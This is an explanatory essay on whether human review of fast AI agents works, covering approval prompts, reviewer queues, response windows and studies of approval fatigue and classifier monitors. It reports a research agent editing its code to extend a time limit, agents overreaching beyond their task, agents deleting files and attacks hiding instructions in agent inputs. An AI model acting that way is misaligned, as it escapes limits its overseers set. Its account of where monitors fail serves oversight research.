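# Human oversight of fast-acting AI agents: what makes it effective rather than nominal

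## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent?

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person watches, limits or corrects what the agent does. An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, pursues a goal on someone's behalf by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Agents write and run code, file expense claims and change customer records, often with nobody watching. Companies that build or use them often cite human oversight as the protection against agents' mistakes, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Whether the person overseeing an agent can change anything depends on how the agent works and when the person gets involved.

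### From a request to its effects

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to "clean up old files in our storage account", which is disk space the company rents from a cloud provider. The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes its actions on, holds its permissions and can block it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and agents generally follow the same basic cycle. The harness adds its standing instructions and a list of available tools to the request, then sends all of this to the model as text. The model returns either a tool call, which is a request for one action such as running a command, sending a message or changing a record, or a final message, which contains no tool call and ends the cycle. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to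 the text and queries the model again. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

In the storage case, the first call might list the folders and the second might fetch the date each file last changed. The model then produces a plan to delete every file unchanged for a year. The agent issues deletion commands folder by folder, and at the end the administrator reads a message saying that it has removed 41,000 old files. People see that message rather than the run's actual effect, which is that the files are gone.

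The administrator meant abandoned drafts, but "unchanged for a year" also covers signed contracts, last year's accounts and a folder called "export_old" that the payroll program reads every month. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, calls this difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. Things can go wrong when the model turns the goal into a plan or the plan into commands. A user who gives an agent a goal therefore also leaves it to decide how to pursue that goal. One of the report's examples is The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past the time limit that the developers had set, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The developers would have wanted it to make the experiments faster.

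### In the loop and on the loop

Most descriptions of oversight use one of two phrases. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting while a person watches and may step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The two arrangements differ most clearly when the person does nothing. If the administrator is at lunch and the harness shows her an approval prompt (a message asking her to allow or refuse one proposed action) before each deletion, the agent deletes no files while she is away, but if she is on the loop, it goes ahead with every deletion.

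A well-known scale of automation from human factors research places approval and veto on neighbouring steps. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think this obscures a difference in kind, and for agents they are surely right, because when the human stops paying attention, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead. But an administrator who clicks "allow" out of habit lets through the same deletions as one who isn't there to veto them.

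From this, Baum and Laux argue that only the switch counts as oversight, because a person whose click the process needs in order to run is part of the process. This is partly a matter of definition. Someone who reads a prompt and refuses to delete the payroll folder has prevented the harm, whatever her role is called, and Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles. Users of AI agents usually do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user who must police the task also wants it finished.

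### Before, during and after

Passi and Singh divide oversight by time into steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Before the run, the administrator can exclude the finance folders, limit the agent's permissions to one folder, or tell the harness to ask her if a command would touch more than 500 files. During the run, she can watch the agent, refuse its requests or stop it. Afterwards, she can read the log, restore what can be restored and change the instructions for next time.

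Some products add an intermediate step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode of its coding agent in which the user reviews and approves a whole plan before the agent acts, because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. This lets the user focus on the strategy, where their judgement may matter most. But the plan may not specify everything the agent will do. An administrator can approve "delete files unchanged for a year" without learning that "export_old" is among them.

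Baum and Laux distinguish reviews by whether the person can intervene before the particular action takes effect. How soon the review happens is a poor guide to this. A reviewer who checks a list of proposed deletions the next morning, while the files still exist, can stop those deletions, but one who sees the list a second after the files are permanently deleted can only improve the next run. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, make the same point about checkpoints that come after a payment, a sent message or a changed record. They also examined 63 public papers and documents on agents and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6 and means of recovery in 2. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and a control may exist without being publicly documented, so the figures reflect what developers and researchers write about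 more than what they build.

Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss problems that appear only across many actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. By the end of the week most of the refusals have fallen on students, which the professor would never have wanted, yet a reviewer would not have blocked any single refusal. Checking every message would make the agent pointless, while a periodic look at the totals would come after the students had been turned away. Baum and colleagues conclude that the professor has to set out beforehand what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must hand back to her, and then revise this after looking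 at what happened. Their argument is philosophical and not backed by a trial, but it is hard to see how more approval prompts would solve the problem in their example.

### Effective and nominal oversight

An overseer can be present at any of these moments and make no difference. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which implies a comparison. For a given kind of harmful action:

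*effect of the overseer = P(harm averted with the overseer) − P(harm averted without the overseer)*

P is probability, and "averted" means prevented, stopped or reversed in time. Oversight is effective if the difference is measurably above zero. It is nominal if a company has assigned, consulted or recorded an overseer who rarely changes the outcome. Severity needs a separate measure, because an overseer who halts the clean-up after 300 files has failed to prevent the harm but has still saved most of the data.

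The second term is easy to forget. For example, an agent might start 20 clean-up runs, each of which would destroy something the company needs. Without a reviewer, 12 of the deletions fail because somebody locked those files years ago and the storage service blocks the deletion. With a reviewer, 13 fail. The company can truthfully report that 13 of 20 harmful deletions failed under human oversight, but the reviewer accounts for only one run in 20, or five percentage points.

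*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds such a comparison into a test. Its overseers are AI models, and the agents they watch make honest mistakes in the simulated back office of an online shop, so the method carries over to human overseers but the scores don't. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or a cancellation, the overseer sees the run so far and may replace the pending action, but only once per run. The software then restores the shop to that moment and lets the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The overseer's score is the difference between the two success rates, so it gets no credit for recoveries the agent would have made alone.

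Canale and Soulis also mixed in runs that were going to succeed and deducted five points for every intervention. Some such penalty is necessary. A reviewer who refuses every deletion has a perfect catch rate (the share of harmful actions she blocks), but her false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions she blocks) is also 100 per cent, and the storage account never gets cleaned.

One result suggests that skill at explaining failures afterwards is weak evidence of skill at preventing them, which matters when organisations choose overseers. The model GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failed runs afterwards but the weakest of five at live oversight. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower at preventing failures than at explaining them.

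In the storage account example, the company now names a reviewer and gives her a dashboard with a pause button. The dashboard shows a progress bar, the number of tool calls and the number of errors. Deleting the payroll folder causes no error, so the display stays green. The pause button stops the model from making further tool calls, but the agent has already sent the storage service a bulk deletion job, which keeps running. The same files would be deleted just as quickly without the reviewer, the dashboard or the pause button.

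This arrangement would pass a feature checklist. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure detection, intervention quality, and recovery, not just whether an "approval widget" exists. Gaube and colleagues warn that a poor design of this sort makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

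### What an overseer needs

Two accounts try to state what has to be true of an overseer who does make a difference. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A dead stop button is what they call a "pseudo-option".
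- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: she can decide on any course open to her and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

Passi and Singh watched scientists evaluate agents in a biology laboratory. They say oversight requires knowing what the system can do and how it fails, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time when it goes wrong. The lists overlap a good deal, but removing one condition at a time shows where they differ.

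| What is missing | What happens to the payroll folder | Where the condition appears |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the effect | The reviewer spots the folder and presses pause. The bulk job runs on. | Sterz and colleagues: causal power. Passi and Singh: intervention. |
| Knowledge | She reads every folder name but has no idea that payroll depends on "export_old". | Sterz and colleagues: epistemic access. Passi and Singh: knowledge. |
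| Observation | She knows the account by heart. Her screen shows "removing old files, step 3 of 5". | Sterz and colleagues: epistemic access. Passi and Singh: observation. |
| Control in advance | She can stop the agent but cannot confine it to one folder, so every run puts the whole account at risk. | Sterz and colleagues: causal power. Passi and Singh: control. |
| Timeliness | She finds the mistake and presses a working button four minutes after the last file went. | Sterz and colleagues: no separate condition. Passi and Singh: timely intervention. |
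| Self-control | After hours of harmless requests her attention has gone, and she allows the deletion unread. | Sterz and colleagues only. |
| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on the storage bill, so she lets a doubtful deletion through. | Sterz and colleagues only. |

The split between knowledge and observation is useful in practice because gaps in knowledge call for training or a better choice of reviewer, while gaps in observation call for a better display. Passi and Singh also order the conditions, with intervention depending on the other three. Builders nevertheless tend to supply intervention first, since a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh's list omits the overseer's own state of mind. They treat time, training and authority as things the employer owes her, which partly addresses her state of mind but would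 miss the reviewer with the bonus.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also required for moral responsibility. On their account, the reviewer with the useless button is not responsible for the lost payroll files, even if the form names her as the "responsible person". People in her position seem to feel something similar. In the experiment *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice.

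Neither list is enough to show that an oversight arrangement is effective. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because that varies with the setting, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A reviewer may seem to meet every condition and still catch nothing. The comparison of outcomes would reveal this failure, and the lists would then help explain it.

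### What speed takes away first

According to Sterz and colleagues, time pressure undermines an overseer's epistemic access and, in extreme cases, her causal power. With a few seconds to react to a warning, she may not understand what it is about. With only a split second to override, she cannot press the button in time. For agents, this suggests that overseers lose understanding before they lose the ability to intervene. Reading a command and working out what it will do takes longer than clicking, so at some speeds a reviewer can still press the pause button but no longer knows whether to. Passi and Singh find monitoring harder than auditing because the overseer faces the same mass of detail while the agent is still acting.

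How long a reviewer keeps causal power depends on the response window, the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment its effect can no longer be prevented or undone. If the storage service keeps deleted files for 14 days, she has up to two weeks to restore them. If it keeps nothing, the window closes when the command runs. A long window preserves her power to act but doesn't alert her to the problem, so the payroll files are restored only if someone notices within those 14 days that they were needed. Self-control and good intentions probably weaken more slowly, over hours of uneventful watching or as the queue of waiting tasks grows.

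Limits that people set in advance work best. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to correct, although a person can adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, a harness can refuse every deletion in a finance folder as quickly as the agent proposes it. But people have to foresee what needs protecting. They would know to protect "export_old", for example, only if they knew before the run began that payroll reads it. Passi and Singh observe that thin instructions leave too much to the agent, while spelling out every important detail takes so much effort that delegating is no longer worthwhile.

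## How many agent actions can a person review?

Nobody can list in advance every folder worth protecting, so companies also ask people to review what an agent does while it works. This review has two limits. The capacity limit is that actions needing review must not arrive faster than the reviewers can deal with them. The timing limit is that somebody must notice and stop a harmful action before its effect becomes permanent. Reviewers can still be too slow to stop a harmful deletion even when they have enough time to review every action.

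### The capacity limit

Over any long stretch of work, reviewers keep up only if

*actions needing review per minute × minutes per review < number of reviewers*

The left side is the number of people the work would keep busy without a break. Suppose the agent clearing out the storage account makes 20 tool calls a minute and each review takes 15 seconds, or a quarter of a minute. Then 20 × 0.25 = 5, so reviewing everything fully occupies five people, and they fall behind if any of them pauses. In 15 seconds, someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 60 words, which is enough for a command and a line explaining it but not for a list of the files in the folder.

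Few companies would pay five people to watch one agent. The harness can instead send a reviewer only the calls that delete or overwrite something. If those are 2% of calls, one agent produces 0.4 requests a minute, which takes up 10% of one reviewer's time. Eight agents take up 80%, so in theory she could handle almost two more.

In practice the wait becomes a problem first, because requests don't arrive evenly. Three agents may ask within the same few seconds and then none for a minute, and she can't save up the idle minute for the next rush. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple model of this, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews that vary in length. If λ is the average number of requests a minute and μ the average number she can complete in a minute, then

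*average wait plus review = 1 / (μ − λ) minutes*

If the reviewer can complete 4 reviews a minute and eight agents together send 3.2 requests a minute, each request takes 1 / (4 − 3.2) = 1.25 minutes on average, or 75 seconds. The request waits in the queue for 60 of those seconds, and the review takes the other 15.

| Agents | Share of the reviewer's time | Average wait plus review |
|---|---|---|
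| 1 | 10% | 17 seconds |
| 4 | 40% | 25 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 75 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 150 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | None: the backlog grows without limit |

The ninth agent brings no more work than the second did, yet it doubles the delay for everyone.

The model is rough. If every review took exactly 15 seconds, the average for eight agents would fall to 45 seconds. The average would rise if requests came in bursts, as they may when a shared service fails and all eight agents ask about it at once. The model also assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones wait. If each agent halts until it has an answer, ten agents can never have more than ten requests outstanding, and overload leaves agents idle instead of producing a growing backlog.

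Agents that share a reviewer also compete for that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that Codex users already run several agents at once, and models a person who can answer at most one question per period. A question that an agent could have settled alone may then delay one that only the person can answer. So an agent that asks about everything looks careful when judged by itself but makes the others less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds a reviewer who tires as requests mount up, and finds that safety is highest when agents ask about only some of their actions. This result comes from a model without human reviewers, so experiments are needed to measure how often real people catch problems in what they read.

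### The timing limit

For any one harmful action, a person can intervene only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect ≤ response window*

A watcher who is on the loop may need 20 seconds to notice something odd on the dashboard, 30 to work out what it means, and another 10 for her stop command to reach the storage service, for a total of one minute. A permanent deletion that starts without warning and takes two seconds will finish before she notices anything, even if she has nothing else to watch. Adding a second watcher doesn't help if he also needs a minute.

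A reviewer who takes a minute to stop an agent from deleting files has acted in time if the storage service keeps deleted files for 14 days. If the deletions are permanent and the full job would take ten minutes at a steady pace, she loses about a tenth of the files. An agent can give her more time by showing its plan before it acts. If the plan names the folder "export_old" and appears five minutes before the deletions begin, she has those five minutes to step in, provided she knows what the folder is for.

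Attackers can leave a person very little time to respond. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an AI-assisted intruder moved on through a network in 27 seconds. The paper concludes that no process in which a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act can intervene in that time. This conclusion supports the paper's proposal to use software instead, but it is hard to dispute for that step of the attack, though a person might still limit what the intruder does next.

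The two limits interact because time in the queue uses up the response window. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, therefore treats passing an action to a human as ineffective if the expected wait exceeds the time within which someone can still undo the action. This makes whether a human is in the loop "a measurable property of the queueing system". The framing is useful, but testing the average is lenient. With eight agents, the average of 75 seconds is well within a two-minute window, yet in the simple model about one request in five takes longer than two minutes, compared with fewer than one in a hundred with four agents.

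### How many robots can one person run?

Robotics researchers were working on this problem long before language models could use tools. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. They estimated it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction effort, which is roughly how long the person needs to put it right:

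*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort*

In the storage example, each agent sends a request every 150 seconds on average, with 135 seconds of neglect and 15 of review, so the fan-out is ten. With ten agents, the backlog also grows without limit, so fan-out should be read as an upper bound, not as a comfortable workload.

Olsen and Goodrich expected real operators to fall short of the theoretical fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. An operator with more robots has to work out which one needs attention next, and then understand its situation. They thought this second task, which they called context acquisition, probably limited fan-out more than anything else, whatever the robots could do. Someone reviewing agents faces the same problem when switching from a deletion to a customer refund to a change in the payroll program. If switching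 raises the average review from 15 seconds to 30, eight agents need 1.6 reviewers instead of 0.8.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured delays that the fan-out formula leaves out. Twelve people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones that had to strike a series of targets on time. A drone in trouble spent on average 81.5 seconds waiting while the operator worked on its problem. When the operator was dealing with another drone first, it queued for a further 35 seconds. When the operator hadn't realised that anything was wrong, the delay averaged 263.7 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell added the last two delays to the formula:

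*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

This correction cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%. In the storage example, the same correction lowers the maximum number of agents the reviewer can oversee from ten to four if each request waits 30 seconds before she sees it.

One version of the drone experiment closely resembles having a human on the loop. The computer armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators had much less to do, but they still lost track of drones, and predicted capacity still fell by 36%. In another version, the computer pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak evidence. The finding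 that unnoticed problems caused a large share of the delay is stronger evidence, because it held under both light and heavy workloads. It also suggests that an approval prompt has an advantage over a dashboard because it alerts the operator when a decision is needed.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the reviewer with eight agents is overloaded and could handle at most seven. The queueing model doesn't include this effect, because in it she reviews equally well whether she is busy 10% or 80% of the time.

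People also make errors when they have too little to do. In the experiment *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving cars and handed any that needed help to a separate operator. They monitored best with five to seven cars and could cope with nine for a while. With three, they tended to micromanage and call for interventions the cars didn't need. Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise ranged from two to 12, partly because most studies had combined monitoring with hands-on control, which takes longer in some tasks than in others.

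I would not carry any of these numbers over to AI agents.

None of them transfers directly. The simplest robot in Olsen and Goodrich's account stops when it meets an obstacle, but an agent deleting the payroll folder keeps working at full speed with no drop in performance. Neglect time is therefore a fair guide to how long an agent stays productive but a poor one to how long it stays safe. More broadly, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight evidence it draws on predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the findings transfer. The structure of the problem does carry over, since switching and unnoticed trouble still reduce a capacity that looked sufficient in theory.

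### Anthropic's figures on its own staff

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the interactive agents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked about six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything those agents wrote.

The average varies widely by department. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) puts weekly reading time per person at 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At the capacity limit, each engineer would need between ten and eleven people reading full time.

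These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and cover only reading. Checking whether a change to a payroll program is safe takes longer than reading it. But much of what agents write needs no human reader. If only 2% needed one, an engineer could read that part in about eight and a half hours a week, assuming that something reliably picked out the right 2%.

The six-to-one ratio compares hours of work, so it doesn't give the number of actions per reviewer. According to Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, Wilmers and colleagues counted only interactive sessions that employees started themselves, added up the hours of subagents (helpers that an agent launches to work in parallel), and assumed a 40-hour week for every employee. Park also notes that Anthropic was studying itself, released no raw data and tripled in size within a year. A company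 that builds agents and has reorganised its work around them probably uses them far more than most, so its figures are better read as a sign of where heavy use leads than as an estimate for an ordinary office.

They also do not show that unread output does harm. According to Park, code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reverted than code the same people had written themselves in the same month and part of the codebase. This is some reassurance about everyday quality, but little about rare destructive actions, which would barely affect such an average.

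The study also found that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for human input (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, ‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’). This is roughly what overload looks like when agents stop and wait for an answer. The waiting is harmless for safety, and Hochstein observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But idle agents give people a reason to answer faster or to let agents take more actions without asking.

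Anthropic's engineers also found it hard to tell which requests were urgent. Hochstein quotes one who compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. When all requests look equally urgent, reviewers can't pick out the serious one to handle first. Software could rank the requests, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that a bad ranking may be worse than taking each in turn. In their example, a security guard's screen shows whichever camera detects the most movement, so during a windstorm the guard is shown trees.

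### Which remedies relax which limit?

A company whose reviewer can't keep up with eight agents has four obvious options. The table shows the effect of each on the storage example, where waiting and review together take an average of 75 seconds before any change.

| Change | New average | Effect on the timing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reviews: 1% of calls instead of 2% | 25 seconds | Shortens the queue only |
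| Faster reviews: 10 seconds instead of 15 | 21 seconds | Shortens the queue and the decision |
| More reviewers: two people sharing one queue | 18 seconds | Shortens the queue only |
| Slower agents: 10 calls a minute instead of 20 | 25 seconds | Shortens the queue, and widens the response window only if the pause falls before the harmful effect |

All four ease the capacity limit, but with different drawbacks. Sending fewer calls to a person leaves more harmful ones unreviewed unless the selection improves. Faster reviews improve oversight if a better display saves the reviewer from searching for information, but weaken it if she just reads less. A second reviewer costs a salary. Slowing the agents makes them less useful to the company, an objection Olsen and Goodrich raised about slowing down robots.

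None of the first three can save files from a two-second deletion if nothing delays it. Limiting the agent to ten calls a minute doesn't help either, because each deletion still takes two seconds. A five-minute delay between the request and the deletion would save the files, as would a harness that holds the call until she answers or a storage service that keeps deleted files.

Companies can decide in advance what happens when the review load gets too high. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and level of risk. Above that load, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *SARC* ties staffing to the rule that determines which actions go to a person, because anyone who changes that rule to send more actions also commits the company to more review work. It also requires the system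 to treat a request as refused by default if no reviewer can deal with it while the action is still reversible.

That default would protect the payroll folder at lunchtime, but it would also block every legitimate deletion while the reviewer was away. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the cost of these delays as convex, so each further task in the queue adds at least as much cost as the one before. A company that relies on refusal by default still needs enough reviewers to keep the queue short, or its staff will have good reason to switch the default off.

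## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

Even if a short queue gets the request to delete "export_old" to the reviewer in time, she still has to refuse it. The queueing model assumes she will, but studies of people who supervise agents suggest that this is a poor assumption. In the largest of these studies, people approved about six out of every seven dangerous commands.

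### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier model, rather than the user, reviews each tool call and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment on how well people do the classifier's job.

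Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

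The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This is usually called approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many approval prompts, most of them harmless. In the storage example, eight agents send the reviewer 3.2 requests a minute, so she would reach her fiftieth in about 16 minutes.

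The decline is less certain than the overall catch rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points in their sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly people who click quickly, some of the drop reflects that habit rather than fatigue.

### What a person adds to the automated check

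The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, 943 would have failed to get it. That is 89.6%, against 89.0% for the classifier alone. Compared with letting everything through, a tester working alone raises the catch rate by 13.6 percentage points. Behind the classifier, the same tester raises it by 0.6. The general rule is

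*gain from adding a person = share of dangerous actions the check misses × share of those the person catches*

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands (11.0% of the total), and the testers blocked 6 of those (5.2%), so they caught an additional 0.6% of all dangerous commands. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked. They may have done worse on the ones it missed because some dangerous commands are hard for both people and the classifier to recognize. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

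Either figure could be very different elsewhere. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which an earlier Claude model carried out maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old files, with some instructions more specific than others. Auto mode missed 81% of the 142 actions that another Claude model, with some human checking, judged it should have blocked. A person who caught 13.6% of those misses would raise the share of such actions caught by 11 percentage points.

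The share of dangerous actions a reviewer catches depends on what she knows. A reviewer from the finance department might know that payroll reads the "export_old" folder every month, which a classifier couldn't learn from the command to delete it. The testers lacked this advantage because the projects weren't theirs.

In Anthropic's comparison, people also made their decisions separately from the classifier, so the table doesn't show how they would behave when working alongside it. A reviewer who sees only a handful of doubtful commands a day might read each one properly, or she might assume that the classifier has already dealt with anything serious.

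### How much weight can the result bear?

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result when announcing a default that the result supports. Its account doesn't include the commands, the number of different commands or the criteria for "clearly dangerous". Readers therefore can't check these choices, which affect both catch rates.

The test environment probably made people less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. Several interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works in an isolated environment, and 82% of those who answered the permission questions were more willing to grant requests there. The testers had nothing of their own to lose and may have reasoned the same way. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people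 more careful. Developers working on their own code may well do better than 13.6%, but they would need to do far better to come near the classifier's 89%.

The experiment's results also don't show how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked harmless commands. In the stress test that besthub.dev describes, auto mode blocked 19.8% of harmless actions. That test was small and used an older model, but a false alarm rate near that level would lead many users to turn auto mode off.

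The programmer Simon Willison, who often writes about the security of AI agents, finds the result believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He calls for more independent confirmation of a different claim in the same announcement, about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

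An independent experiment with a different kind of task supports the same conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to an airport trip. Eleven served the day's stated goals, and seven went beyond them, for example by phoning the airport unasked or reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

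The study compared three safeguards: approving each action, leaving the decision to a model, and writing rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 113 participants' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. One reason may be that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the approval prompts back. The study shows that people also let unwanted actions through outside Anthropic's test and outside programming. It doesn't confirm the 13.6%, because this sort of overreach is milder than a destructive command and easier to mistake for help.

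### What users approve in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier figure, published in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), was 93%.

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether people catch dangerous actions. If 2 in 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all prompts, while someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Distinguishing between them requires testing reviewers with commands known to be dangerous.

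The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. The two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of caution, because a plan contains more to disagree with and rejecting one often means "do it another way". But the gap fits how people divide the work with an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Plans cover decisions that users still make, while permission prompts usually cover details that users have already left to the agent.

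The approval prompt also gives the user less information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

Plans seem to help mainly by preventing problematic actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. When supervision centred on a plan, the agents took fewer problematic actions, but people did not improve as much at stopping the ones that still occurred. If a company moves from prompts to plans, its reviewers therefore probably won't get much better at catching the deletion of "export_old" once the agent proposes it.

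Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, according to Anthropic. Some of these rules allow any command. Far more allow anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

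These settings lower the value of human review further. Suppose dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and users catch 13.6% of those they see. If a quarter of sessions show no prompts, the overall catch rate falls to about 10%. Standing rules that remove prompts from the other sessions would lower it even more.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and counted problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. A prompt to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. People report failures more often than near misses, so these numbers don't measure how often review prevents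 damage.

### What developers say they do

Developers' own accounts of how they review requests are somewhat more favorable. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

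Three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and they should have caught more if they had done the same. Either the two groups differ or people overestimate how closely they look.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to fix this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A company that picks its most careful code reviewer to approve agent actions may therefore gain little.

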